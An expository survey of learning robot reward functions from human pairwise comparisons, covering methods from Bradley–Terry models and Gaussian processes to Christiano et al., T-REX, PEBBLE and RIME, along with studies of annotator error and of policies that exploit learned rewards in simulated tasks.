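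The user study had 15 people in simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 with a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by each rule and shuffled together. In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the motion those questions led to. Before starting, participants ranked the features in plain words to help them answer consistently, so an ordinary user would probably be less consistent.

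Bıyık and colleagues also add an "About Equal" button. The model for it includes a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive, and the probability of choosing A becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (R(A) − R(B))))

If the two scores are equal and δ is 1, the person picks A 27 per cent of the time, B 27 per cent and "About Equal" 46 per cent. In simulation, the "About Equal" button reduced the number of wrong answers. In the same framework, someone sets the minimum information, in bits, that each question must be expected to provide, and the program stops once no available question meets its minimum. Waiting for a better question later would not help, because further answers to the same kind of question bring diminishing returns.

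A robot that uses information gain can identify easy questions only if its model of the person is right. Information gain also doesn't account for how the person interprets the questions. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that questions that are informative for the robot may seem arbitrary or misleading to people.

### Rewards with a peak in the middle

A weighted sum can only reward having more of a feature or having less of it. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of mini-golf to show why this is a problem. A Fetch robot hits a ball towards eight targets and can vary only the speed and angle of the shot. A linear reward in these two features can give higher scores to harder or softer shots, and to shots further left or right, so the highest-scoring shot is always near a corner of the range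 and never at a target in the middle. A programmer could add the distance to each target as a feature, but would need to know where the targets are.

A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, avoids this restriction. It assumes that shots with similar features have similar scores, and that this correlation weakens as the features become less alike. When a person prefers shot A to shot B, the estimated scores near A rise and those near B fall, while the scores of shots unlike either remain uncertain. The learned reward can peak anywhere. The program sets the score of one arbitrary trajectory to zero, since comparisons don't determine a zero point, and picks pairs by information gain.

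Ten people each privately gave the eight targets different scores, from 2 to 9. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five test questions. The robot then played the shot each method had learned was best, and the person rated each shot out of nine.

| Reward and choice of pairs | Test answers predicted | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen pairs | 74% | 6.9 |
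| Gaussian process, random pairs | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, chosen pairs | 62% | 3.4 |

Even with random questions, the flexible reward produced better-rated shots than the linear reward did with carefully chosen questions. But the task was designed to be hard for a linear reward, and the linear model learned faster in simulations where the true reward was linear. The Gaussian process also needs a lot of computation when there are many features, and a person still has to choose those features. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) reduced the reliance on hand-chosen features in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. They kept the driving task's hand-coded features and trained a neural network on the comparisons to add another, which improved the predictions of people's choices.

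### Getting more from each person

A program can learn much about the weights from a demonstration before it asks its first question. Bıyık describes a method called DemPref, which first uses demonstrations to narrow the belief over weights and then uses comparisons to refine it. In the two-feature example, a demonstration of brisk driving at a safe distance would suggest that both weights are positive, so the program could start with questions about how the person trades speed against distance. The demonstration doesn't have to be very good, because the comparisons can correct the belief later. Bıyık shows that the demonstrations should come first. The program can then adapt its questions to them, whereas questions chosen beforehand may cover what the demonstrations would have shown anyway.

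Richer answers can give the robot more information about the weights. Bıyık and colleagues' work on easy questions also lets a person pick the best of several motions, using Luce's rule. Picking the best of four gives up to 2 bits. Ranking all four gives up to 4.6 bits, since there are 24 possible orders, but the person has to watch and remember four motions. People can also indicate how *much* better one motion is. An answer of "much better" is evidence against weights that score the two motions nearly equally, as well as those that favour the other motion. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about features to the comparisons. In a laboratory study of driving style, people preferred the car trained this way to one trained on comparisons alone, and found the training a better experience.

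All these studies relied on a few people who each answered many questions. Jain, Das and colleagues (2014), in *PlanIt*, had already taken the opposite approach with a public website, where non-experts watched short videos of a simulated robot moving through bedrooms and living rooms. They marked parts of each path as bad, neutral or good instead of comparing pairs. For example, they could mark a part as bad if the robot passed between a person and the television. The site collected labels for 2,500 paths in 122 environments.

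The annotators didn't say what they objected to, and in a busy room a path may disturb several people at once. The program therefore alternated between estimating which activity each bad stretch had disturbed and adjusting its map of where a robot is unwelcome during that activity, fitting 30 parameters in all. Jain and colleagues tested it on rooms it had not seen by checking how often it ranked a worse path above a better one. After training on the other type of room, it made this mistake 27 per cent of the time in bedrooms and 17 per cent in living rooms. A hand-written rule that counted interruptions was wrong 30 and 23 per cent of the time, and random scoring was wrong about half the time. With standard errors of 4 to 6 points, the advantage over the hand-written rule is modest. In a demonstration, a two-armed wheeled robot called the PR2 went around a person watching football instead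 of blocking the view.

Researchers still build rewards from hand-chosen features when a short list of features covers the task. *QuickLAP* (2025), a system that learns driving preferences from language as well as actions, uses weights for speed, lane position, leaving the road, cones, other cars and puddles. In one of its simulated scenarios, the intended weights are 40 for cones and 3 for puddles, and a person can easily read and correct them. Nobody can write such a list for a robot that sees its surroundings through a camera and handles unfamiliar objects. Neural networks can learn a reward without one, but they have far more parameters to fit. The golf-playing robot, which used hand-chosen features, needed 15 answers per person, while Christiano and colleagues typically used 700 to train a neural network.

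## 2017 to 2021: neural reward models trained on pairs of short clips

Christiano and colleagues made 700 answers suffice for a neural network by collecting them while the robot learned, so that new questions showed behaviour the robot had just produced. Their loop has three processes, which run at the same time:

1. The policy controls a simulated robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the learned reward.
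2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the latest trajectories and sends them to an annotator. Each clip lasts 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the robot.
3. The reward model, a network that outputs a number for each step, trains on the answers collected so far and passes its new scores to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

The reward model is an ensemble of three small networks. Each trains on its own random sample of the answers, with some held back to check for overfitting. The program normalises the three outputs and averages them to get the reward. It also chooses which pairs of clips to ask about by picking those on which the three networks' predictions differ most. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss from the first section, adjusted to allow for occasional random answers.

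A quarter of the comparisons show an untrained policy moving at random. The rate of new comparisons then falls to half its initial level after 2 million training steps and to a quarter of that level after 6 million. The reward model has to be usable from the start, but it also needs comparisons of situations that the robot reaches only once it has some skill.

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's attempts and then discards them. This suits a reward that keeps changing, because the algorithm never learns from an outdated reward model's scores.

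The contractors knew nothing about the algorithm or the simulated robots, but they had instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen", along with a list of what counted as better. For the one-legged Hopper, the first priority was how far the robot's centre moved to the right, and its height broke ties. The experiments therefore test whether comparisons can convey a criterion that the researchers already had in mind. They provide much less evidence about whether comparisons can capture what a non-expert wants.

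### From an answer about a clip to a reward for each moment

The model adds up the rewards in a clip, so each answer pushes up the reward for every step in the chosen clip equally, whether the robot was pulling the door open or standing still. It pushes down the reward for every step in the rejected clip just as hard. The model makes the same forecast whether a gap of 1.5 between two 25-step clips comes from one decisive step or from 25 steps that are each 0.06 better.

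In the earlier microwave example, the annotator preferred a clip of the robot hooking the handle and pulling over one of it hovering nearby. If hovering scores 0, this answer fits a reward of 1 for pulling and 0 for hooking, but it also fits 0.5 for each. Comparing hovering with hooking alone would distinguish the two, but the robot may rarely produce a clip of hooking alone, since successful attempts contain both movements. A policy trained with 0.5 for each can repeatedly hook and release the handle, collecting reward without opening the door.

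Adding up moments also assumes that people judge a clip by the total of its moments. For Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, the contractors' instructions said that being near for a while and then far was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. Suppose the arm is at distances of 1 and 3 in one clip, and 2 and 2 in another. If the reward at each step is minus the distance, both clips total −4. If it is minus the square of the distance, they total −10 and −8, which agrees with the instructions. A sum can therefore represent this rule, but only if the reward falls faster the farther the arm is from the target.

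Clips of a single step would remove the ambiguity about which step deserves credit, but Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results. They also found that cutting clips below one or two seconds saved annotators hardly any time, because people needed some time just to understand what they were looking at. With longer clips, the network learned more from each comparison, though less per frame.

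### What the simulated robots learned

With 700 answers from a simulated annotator, the robots performed nearly as well in all eight tasks as robots trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 answers, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave points for behaviour that usually leads to success later.

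Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were more useful. The contractors were asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this instruction helped more than the bonus for staying upright in the hand-written reward. These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from one training run, while each simulated result is an average of five, and because one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks.

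The best-known result is a backflip, a task with no standard reward, performed by the simulated Hopper robot. One or more of the researchers answered about 900 questions in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. Each question showed two 1.5-second clips, for a total of about 45 minutes of footage, or 1 per cent of what the robot did. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and judged the resulting backflip much less elegant.

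### How a policy exploits a learned reward

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the answers at the start, before the policy had learned anything, and got poor results. In the video game Pong, which they used alongside the robots, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal. The policy that maximised it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up extremely long volleys.

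Accuracy on comparisons does not prevent this. Suppose one behaviour is worth 2 points, a thousand others are worth nothing, and every learned score includes a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The good behaviour outscores a randomly chosen worthless one 92 per cent of the time. But the highest score among the thousand averages about 3.2, so a search for the top score will pick a worthless behaviour almost nine times in ten. Training a policy is a search of this kind, so it tends to favour behaviours that the reward model greatly overrates. Such errors are most likely in situations that no annotator has judged.

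*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) measured the effect on three simulated robot arms, one reaching for a target, one feeding a patient and one scratching a patient's itch. For each task, a simulated annotator supplied 52,326 comparisons before the policy began to train.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
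|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it very fast. It earned 45.0 points of that reward, while the policy that could reach the target earned 3.4, so the reinforcement learning algorithm was not at fault.

The feeding robot shows where such an error comes from. In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network could therefore predict the answers from the *signed* gap between spoon and mouth, which is positive in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and negative behind it. Rewarding a smaller signed gap works until the policy learns to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, where the gap is negative and the reward is even higher.

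Removing inputs irrelevant to the task, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, greatly improved the policies. But someone must then know which inputs matter, much as someone had to choose the features by hand in earlier systems.

Another approach is to keep collecting answers throughout training. Once the policy starts carrying the spoon behind the head, the next clips will show this, annotators will reject them, and the score for that behaviour will fall. If there is another error, the policy then finds it and the cycle repeats. This works only for faults visible in the clips. For example, annotators could not correct the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object until the researchers changed the image.

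### T-REX: comparisons from ranked demonstrations

One well-known method, T-REX, collects all its comparisons in advance and often succeeds. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX starts from a set of demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss to train a reward model that gives higher total reward to the better demonstrations, then trains a policy on that reward.

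The smallest robot experiments used nine demonstrations, which make only 36 pairs. To get more training data, Brown and colleagues cut 50-step clips from the 1,000-step demonstrations and sampled 5,000 pairs of clips. Each clip was given the rank of the demonstration it came from. Some of the resulting labels are wrong, since a good demonstration can contain a clumsy second or two, and all 5,000 are derived from the same 36 judgements. But the cl
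ip pairs give the network many more examples of what better demonstrations have in common.

A robot that learns from ranked demonstrations can outperform the best of them, which is hard to do by copying. If three demonstrations move a robot forward 1, 2 and 3 metres and are ranked by distance, a reward for moving forward explains the ranking and gives 10 metres an even higher score. T-REX beat the best demonstration on two simulated running robots and in seven of eight video games. But another property may explain the ranking equally well and reward different behaviour. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long, close games, much like the failure Christiano and colleagues saw when they collected answers only at the start. On Ant, where the learned reward tracked the true one less closely, the policy did worse than the best demonstration in one of two settings.

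T-REX probably works as often as it does because its demonstrations cover a wide range of skill, whereas clips of an untrained robot all show similar flailing. In the main experiments, the demonstrations were attempts that Brown and colleagues saved at intervals from a program learning the task from the true reward. When they replaced the ranking with the order in which the program had made the attempts, assuming later ones were better, T-REX worked about as well in most cases.

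Errors in the ranking did limited damage. Performance on the Hopper held up until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. For the video games, workers on Mechanical Turk compared the demonstrations, giving six answers for each pair. The majority answer was right for 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

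For the robots, Brown and colleagues also subtracted a standard penalty for using the motors hard. A learned reward has no unit, which matters when a penalty is subtracted from it. They first divided each network's output by its standard deviation, so the balance between running fast and sparing the motors depended on that convention rather than on the ranking.

### PEBBLE: exploring first and reusing old experience

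Most people cannot supply demonstrations of varied quality for every new task. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) changed the loop in three ways to learn more from each comparison while keeping comparisons as the only human input.

The first change comes before any questions. When a robot twitches at random, its clips are hard to tell apart and the answers teach the network little. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of exploration, in which the robot's only reward is for novelty:

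novelty reward = log(distance from this state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

The robot gets more reward for a new posture than for one close to states it has already visited, so after 10,000 steps it has produced a variety of movements to compare. Rewarding novelty removes the need for the human demonstrations that *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used for the same purpose. In that paper, the policy first imitated human players, which typically halved the human time needed.

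Second, PEBBLE replaces on-policy training with an off-policy algorithm called soft actor-critic, which stores every step the robot has taken and learns from it many times. But each step is stored with a reward from the version of the reward model current at the time. A step that scored 0.9 before the annotators had rejected anything similar might deserve 0.1 now. So the third change is to recompute every stored reward each time the reward model changes. This takes only extra computation, because the robot does not have to repeat the movements. The Atari system of Ibarz and colleagues had already done something similar, storing experience without rewards and computing them from the current model when needed.

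On three simulated walking and running robots, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward with 1,400 simulated answers. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), but even with 2,100 answers it fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. In further tests on a four-legged robot, recomputing the rewards improved performance substantially, and exploration improved it further. Exploration also improved the on-policy method on two of the three robots.

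In a few demonstrations, people answered the questions, but they were again the researchers themselves. They taught a Hopper to backflip with 50 answers, while Christiano and colleagues had used about 900. Nobody directly compared the two methods on this task, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The researchers also found that a simulated walker earned the maximum score from its hand-written reward while walking on one leg, and they used 200 answers to teach it to walk on both.

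Tasks with robot arms required many more answers. Lee and colleagues used between 2,500 and 50,000 simulated answers for six tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object into a hole. At the contractors' pace of three to five seconds per answer, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to give 50,000. Success in these tasks depends on a sequence of movements, and no one can compare two ways of moving a block until the robot has learned to grasp it.

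### Starting from a reward learned on other tasks

Opening a window and opening a drawer have a lot in common, yet PEBBLE starts from nothing each time. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, train a reward model on comparisons from older tasks before asking anything about a new one. They use a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that a few corrections can turn into a good model of any of the old tasks. If ψ stands for the starting weights, the weights after one correction on task i are

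ψᵢ = ψ − α × (slope of the loss on task i's comparisons)

where α is the size of the correction. The program then changes ψ so that the *corrected* weights ψᵢ predict the answers well, on average over the tasks. When answers about a new task arrive, the program goes back to ψ and corrects it using all of them together.

After training on ten simulated tasks, the robot arm succeeded almost every time on nearly all of six new ones with 2,500 answers, a twentieth of the most used in the PEBBLE experiments. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from that many. But each of the ten training tasks came in 25 variations with 6,000 comparisons apiece, so producing the starting weights took 1.5 million simulated answers, which the researchers could generate only because they knew the true rewards. The 2,500 answers for new tasks are still a lot, and Hejna and Sadigh concede that the hardest tasks need more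 than they would like.

The smaller budgets made it practical to use real people. Four users, all familiar with robot learning, each gave 48 answers per policy in the Reacher task, and all four got better results than with PEBBLE. Performance began to decline when fewer than about 75 per cent of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. One of the four also trained arms to close a window and a door. PEBBLE failed completely at the window but made progress on the door, which the arm could shut by slamming into it. The pretrained reward instead encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. Pretraining on old tasks can therefore hinder learning when a new task has a simpler solution.

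Hejna and Sadigh finally tested policies on a physical Franka arm, after training them only in simulation on simulated answers. With their method, the arm stopped on average about 6 centimetres from the target point, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE, but their threshold for success was 2.5 centimetres.

### What robot systems of 2026 keep

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) keeps much of the 2017 loop. It trains physical Franka arms on tasks such as folding shorts and setting a table. It still fits a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, adds up scores over time and standardises the result. It can also repeat the cycle of running the latest policy, collecting comparisons of its attempts and retraining.

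Newer methods have annotators compare whole attempts instead of short clips, because two clips from a long task may show different stages of it and be hard to compare. The score at each moment depends on everything the robot has seen up to then, not just the current step. Annotators also compare the attempts separately on criteria such as speed and care, because one overall score cannot represent every set of preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who favours whichever motion wins on two out of position, speed and stability may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

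Later methods have also dropped on-policy training. Torne and colleagues judge that PPO needs too much experience for physical robots, though they accept that it works well in simulation, where experience is quick to collect. The simulator ran through the backflip's 70 hours of experience much faster than real time. A physical robot would have needed almost three days of continuous flipping and falling, and an on-policy algorithm would have discarded each batch of attempts after learning from it. Lee and colleagues argue that slow learning also burdens the annotators, who have to supervise for longer.

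Torne and colleagues instead train the policy on every stored attempt, good or bad, with the attempt's scores as an extra input. The policy learns what an attempt with those scores looks like, and at test time the operator inputs high scores. This method needs no new experience between updates. However, the scale of the learned reward matters again, because scores far above any in the stored data are inputs the policy has never trained on. Standardising the scores for each criterion makes it easier to choose a high target within the range of the data.

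## From 2021: how human answers go wrong and what has been done about it

Early experiments with neural reward models mostly used simulated annotators that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. When researchers do add errors, they often add few. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), for example, tunes its simulated annotators to be right about 95 per cent of the time. Real people can disagree with the assumed reward far more often. In *RIME* (2024), Cheng, Xiong and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a simulated robot learning to backflip, and nearly 40 per cent of the answers contradicted a backflip reward that experts had written by hand.

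The harm done by such answers depends largely on whether they are random or keep favouring the same behaviour.

| Error | Example | Usual effect on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Pressing the wrong button | Gaps shrink but the order survives |
| Near-tie | Two clips look almost the same | Small, since the true gap is small too |
| Attention to the end | Forgetting how the clip began | Late movements count for too much |
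| Disagreement | One person values speed, another care | Gaps shrink, vanish or follow the majority |
| Systematic misunderstanding | The video doesn't show how hard the robot pulls | The highest score moves to the wrong behaviour |

Suppose a careful annotator prefers easing the microwave door open to wrenching it open 90 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.20 between their scores. If a random fifth of the answers are reversed, easing wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the time, and the gap falls to 1.05. Random slips can't change which clip scores higher as long as they affect fewer than half the answers, but they make the order harder to detect. A program needs roughly 2.8 times as many answers to determine which clip people prefer when 20 per cent are reversed, and about 25 times as many when 40 per cent are.

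Slips also shrink large gaps more than small ones. If a fifth of the answers are reversed, a gap of 1.10 becomes 0.62, while a gap of 4.40 becomes 1.34. A robot weighing a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster would underrate the disaster.

Suppose that the annotators can't see the force in the video, and prefer wrenching 70 per cent of the time because it is quicker. The learned gap is then 0.85 in the wrong direction, and more answers only reduce the program's uncertainty about it. The standard simulated walking and running tasks pose a similar problem because their rewards penalise strong motor torques, which nobody can see in a clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the penalty before asking people to compare clips.

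Pooling answers from people who disagree can cancel out their strong preferences. If Ann picks the faster of two clips 90 per cent of the time and Ben picks the more careful one 90 per cent of the time, pooling equal numbers of their answers gives each clip half the votes. The gap between the clips' learned rewards is then ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, the same as if neither person cared. If Ann supplies three quarters of the answers, the faster clip wins 70 per cent of them and the robot learns a weaker version of Ann's preference.

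### An allowance for random answers

Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. Their 2017 system therefore assumes a 10 per cent chance that the annotator answers uniformly at random:

P(A over B) = 0.9 × 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) + 0.05

If people choose A 90 per cent of the time, the plain Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. With the allowance for slips, the logistic part has to equal (0.90 − 0.05) / 0.9 ≈ 0.944, which means odds of 17 to 1 and a gap of ln 17 ≈ 2.83. The plain model gives a smaller gap because it treats slips as real preferences.

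The allowance also reduces the effect of a single mistaken answer. When the learned gap is 5 and an answer contradicts it, the gradient on the gap has size 0.99 in the plain model and 0.11 with the allowance. But the 10 per cent rate of random answers is an assumption. For an annotator who never answers at random, the plain model's gap of 2.20 is right and 2.83 is too large. Answers about a single pair can't show whether an annotator sometimes answers at random, much as answers can't separate an annotator's consistency from the unit of the reward. The formula also never predicts more than 95 per cent agreement, so if people agree 97 per cent of the time, the best-fitting gap is infinite.

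Label smoothing looks like a similar correction but has the opposite effect. It changes the answers instead of the forecast, replacing each 1 with 0.95 and each 0 with 0.05. Agreement of 90 per cent then becomes a target of 86 per cent, and the gap falls to 1.82. Tests of label smoothing have found little benefit, but they therefore don't show whether the 2017 allowance works.

### B-Pref: simulated annotators with faults

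In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested how much different faults in annotators' answers matter. They built six simulated annotators, each with at most one fault, and used them to train PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method. Both algorithms did fairly well with annotators that gave correct answers, skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly with the two that gave wrong answers.

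One of these two, Mistake, reverses 10 per cent of its answers at random. The other, Stoc, follows the Bradley–Terry model with a β of 1, so its error rate depends on the unit of each task's reward. Lee and colleagues present their results as graphs, but Cheng and colleagues later published numerical results for PEBBLE with most of the same annotators, and added a version of Mistake that reverses 30 per cent. The first two columns of results are scores for simulated walking robots, and the last two are success rates for a simulated arm.

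| Annotator | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle: always correct | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Skip: discards a pair if both clips are poor | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Equal: calls small differences a tie | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Myopic: weights the end of the clip | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistake: reverses 10% | 749 | – | 93% | – |
| Mistake: reverses 30% | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

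The Hammer results varied so much between runs that the differences among its first four rows mean little. The drop when 30 per cent of the answers are mistaken is clear in every task, even though those runs had at least twice as many answers as the runs with fewer mistakes.

Skipping and declaring ties sometimes gave better results than perfect answers, and Lee and colleagues saw the same on the Quadruped. Ties probably help because the Oracle reports a clear winner even when two clips differ only slightly, which trains the network to exaggerate the gap, while a tie trains it to predict a gap close to zero. There is also no need to avoid near-ties. When PEBBLE chose pairs that its reward networks were uncertain about, it received more ties than with random pairs but still trained a better policy.

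The Myopic annotator did less harm than might be expected. It multiplies the reward at each step by 0.9 for every step that follows, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65 per cent of the weight. But clips start and end at arbitrary points, so the same movement comes early in some and late in others, and much of the error probably averages out. It would average out less if people compared whole attempts, because grasping always comes before lifting.

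### People may judge decisions instead of rewards

All six of these annotators start from the total reward in a clip. Knox and colleagues question that starting point. The usual model is

P(A over B) = logistic(total reward in A − total reward in B)

where logistic is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry formula. Their alternative replaces total reward with regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. Let V(s) be the most reward that anyone could still collect from state s onwards. When actions have predictable results,

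regret(segment) = V(first state) − (total reward in segment + V(last state))

P(A over B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car starts out safe and ends up heading for the wall, with a crash unavoidable but yet to happen. In clip B, a crash is about to happen, but the driver escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −10.

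| | V at start | Reward in clip | V at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| B: escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The usual model compares rewards of 0 and −1, and predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer the car heading for the wall. The regret model predicts that almost everyone will prefer the escape.

Knox and colleagues used the 1,812 answers from 50 people in their delivery game to test which model describes people better. The average prediction loss on answers held back from fitting was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the usual model and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50, 54 and 57 per cent for the actual answer. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts individual answers well, partly because people could answer "same", and each such answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under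 any model.

In a second test, among pairs with the same difference in collected reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started. The usual model ignores this change in position. With only 18 to 91 answers, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than the usual model.

The game was a small grid, and these participants had learned its rewards as dollar amounts. The regret model assumes that people know the best available move, but a person watching an unfamiliar robot arm may have little idea of it. The result still matters for measuring errors, because an answer can be wrong under one model of choice and right under the other.

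### How people's answers differ from simulated noise

Researchers can measure annotators' error without knowing the true reward by checking how often annotators agree. Agreement depends heavily on the question. In *PROVE* (2026), one annotator judged whether simulated robots had completed household tasks, and a second annotator gave the same verdict on 95.4 per cent of 1,000 attempts. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) reports 92.5 per cent agreement between people describing how robots had failed.

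Asking "Which is better?" produces more disagreement. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators compared 200 pairs of robot videos from each of two sets of tasks, without knowing which policy had produced which video. All three agreed on 78.5 per cent of pairs in one set and 80.0 per cent in the other. With only two options to choose from, two of the three still agreed on each remaining pair, so the average agreement between any two annotators was about 86 per cent in the first set and 87 per cent in the second.

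If every pair had a right answer and slips were independent, these figures would imply that each person was wrong about 7 or 8 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of three less than 2 per cent. But the errors were probably not spread evenly. In a third of the pairs, one robot succeeded and the other failed, which should be easy to judge. If the annotators were unanimous on all of those, they were unanimous on only 68 to 70 per cent of the rest. The instructions also asked for one answer covering smoothness, continuity, task completion and force, so some disagreement may come from different ideas of what "better" means.

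People's answers often agree with one another much more than with a written reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human comparisons of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. In two datasets, 60 and 55 per cent of the answers contradicted the task's reward. Guessing would produce only 50 per cent, so unless the excess is due to chance, the annotators were following some other standard. The paper instead describes the labelling as exceptionally noisy. In its tests on a four-legged robot, randomly reversing answers lowered performance once nearly half were reversed.

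*Residual Reward Models* (2025) suggests what that other standard might be. Five volunteers compared clips labeled with their true total rewards, which they were meant to consult when they couldn't decide. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

The students' 40 per cent "error rate" may have a similar explanation. Cheng and colleagues counted errors against a hand-written reward that they credit to the 2017 work, where a hand-written reward had produced the less elegant backflip. If the students had made random errors 40 per cent of the time, any two of them would have agreed on only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of pairs. The annotators in *R2S-Eval* agreed far more often, though on different tasks. Having several people judge the same backflips would show how much of the 40 per cent was random.

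### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

Checking a learned reward on new comparisons doesn't reliably reveal these errors. Tien and colleagues call it reward misidentification when a reward predicts new comparisons well but produces poor behaviour once a policy maximises it. In their robot-arm experiments, this happened even with perfect answers. They then added four faults modelled on B-Pref's, one at a time: random variation in the answers following the Bradley–Terry model, slightly more weight on the end of the attempt, skipped pairs, and reversal of 10 per cent of the answers.

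Performance fell sharply while the reward models stayed accurate on new comparisons. With two of the faults, the reward model predicted the comparisons at least as well as one trained on perfect answers, but produced a far worse policy. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy did worse than models with 98.5 per cent accuracy that had trained on less data. The rewards learned from faulty answers were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect answers on the states in the training comparisons, but further from it on the states that the policy later visited.

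Skipping was one of the two faults that harmed the policy while raising or preserving accuracy, yet it helped PEBBLE, possibly because PEBBLE collects answers throughout training, whereas Tien and colleagues collected every comparison beforehand. When an annotator skips pairs of poor attempts, the reward model gets little information about which poor behaviour is worse, and in Tien and colleagues' set-up no later answers could supply it.

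Correct answers can also mislead if they depend on information that the reward model lacks. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the feeding robot's inputs, success fell from 97 per cent to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time with the same restricted inputs, so the missing information was needed only to learn the reward. Using the answers only to guide exploration limits this kind of damage.

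### Discarding suspect answers

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, builds on PEBBLE and filters the answers as it learns. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. An answer that strongly contradicts the current reward model is therefore more likely to be a slip. The filter works in three steps:

1. The program computes −ln P for each answer, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to that answer.
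2. It trains only on answers below a threshold, which depends on the largest loss ρ among the answers it trusted in the last round. The basic threshold is −ln ρ + 0.5ρ. If ρ is 0.2, that is 1.71, which excludes answers with a probability below about 18 per cent. An extra tolerance keeps more answers early in training, when the model is often wrong.
3. If −ln P exceeds 6.9, so that the model gave the answer less than one chance in a thousand, the program reverses the answer and trains on it.

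The filter needs a reasonable reward model to start with, so RIME first trains the model to predict the novelty reward from PEBBLE's exploration phase. With 30 per cent of simulated answers reversed, it did much better than PEBBLE:

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
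| PEBBLE, dropping the worst-fitting answers | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The simple rule in the third row, which drops a growing share of answers up to 30 per cent, nearly matched RIME in two tasks. That limit happened to equal the true error rate, which nobody would know in practice. RIME still needed many answers. In the button task with 30 per cent errors, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time with 10,000 answers and 80 per cent with 20,000.

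With 100 answers from the students, RIME trained the robot to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. This result with real non-experts is encouraging, but it comes from one task and five people.

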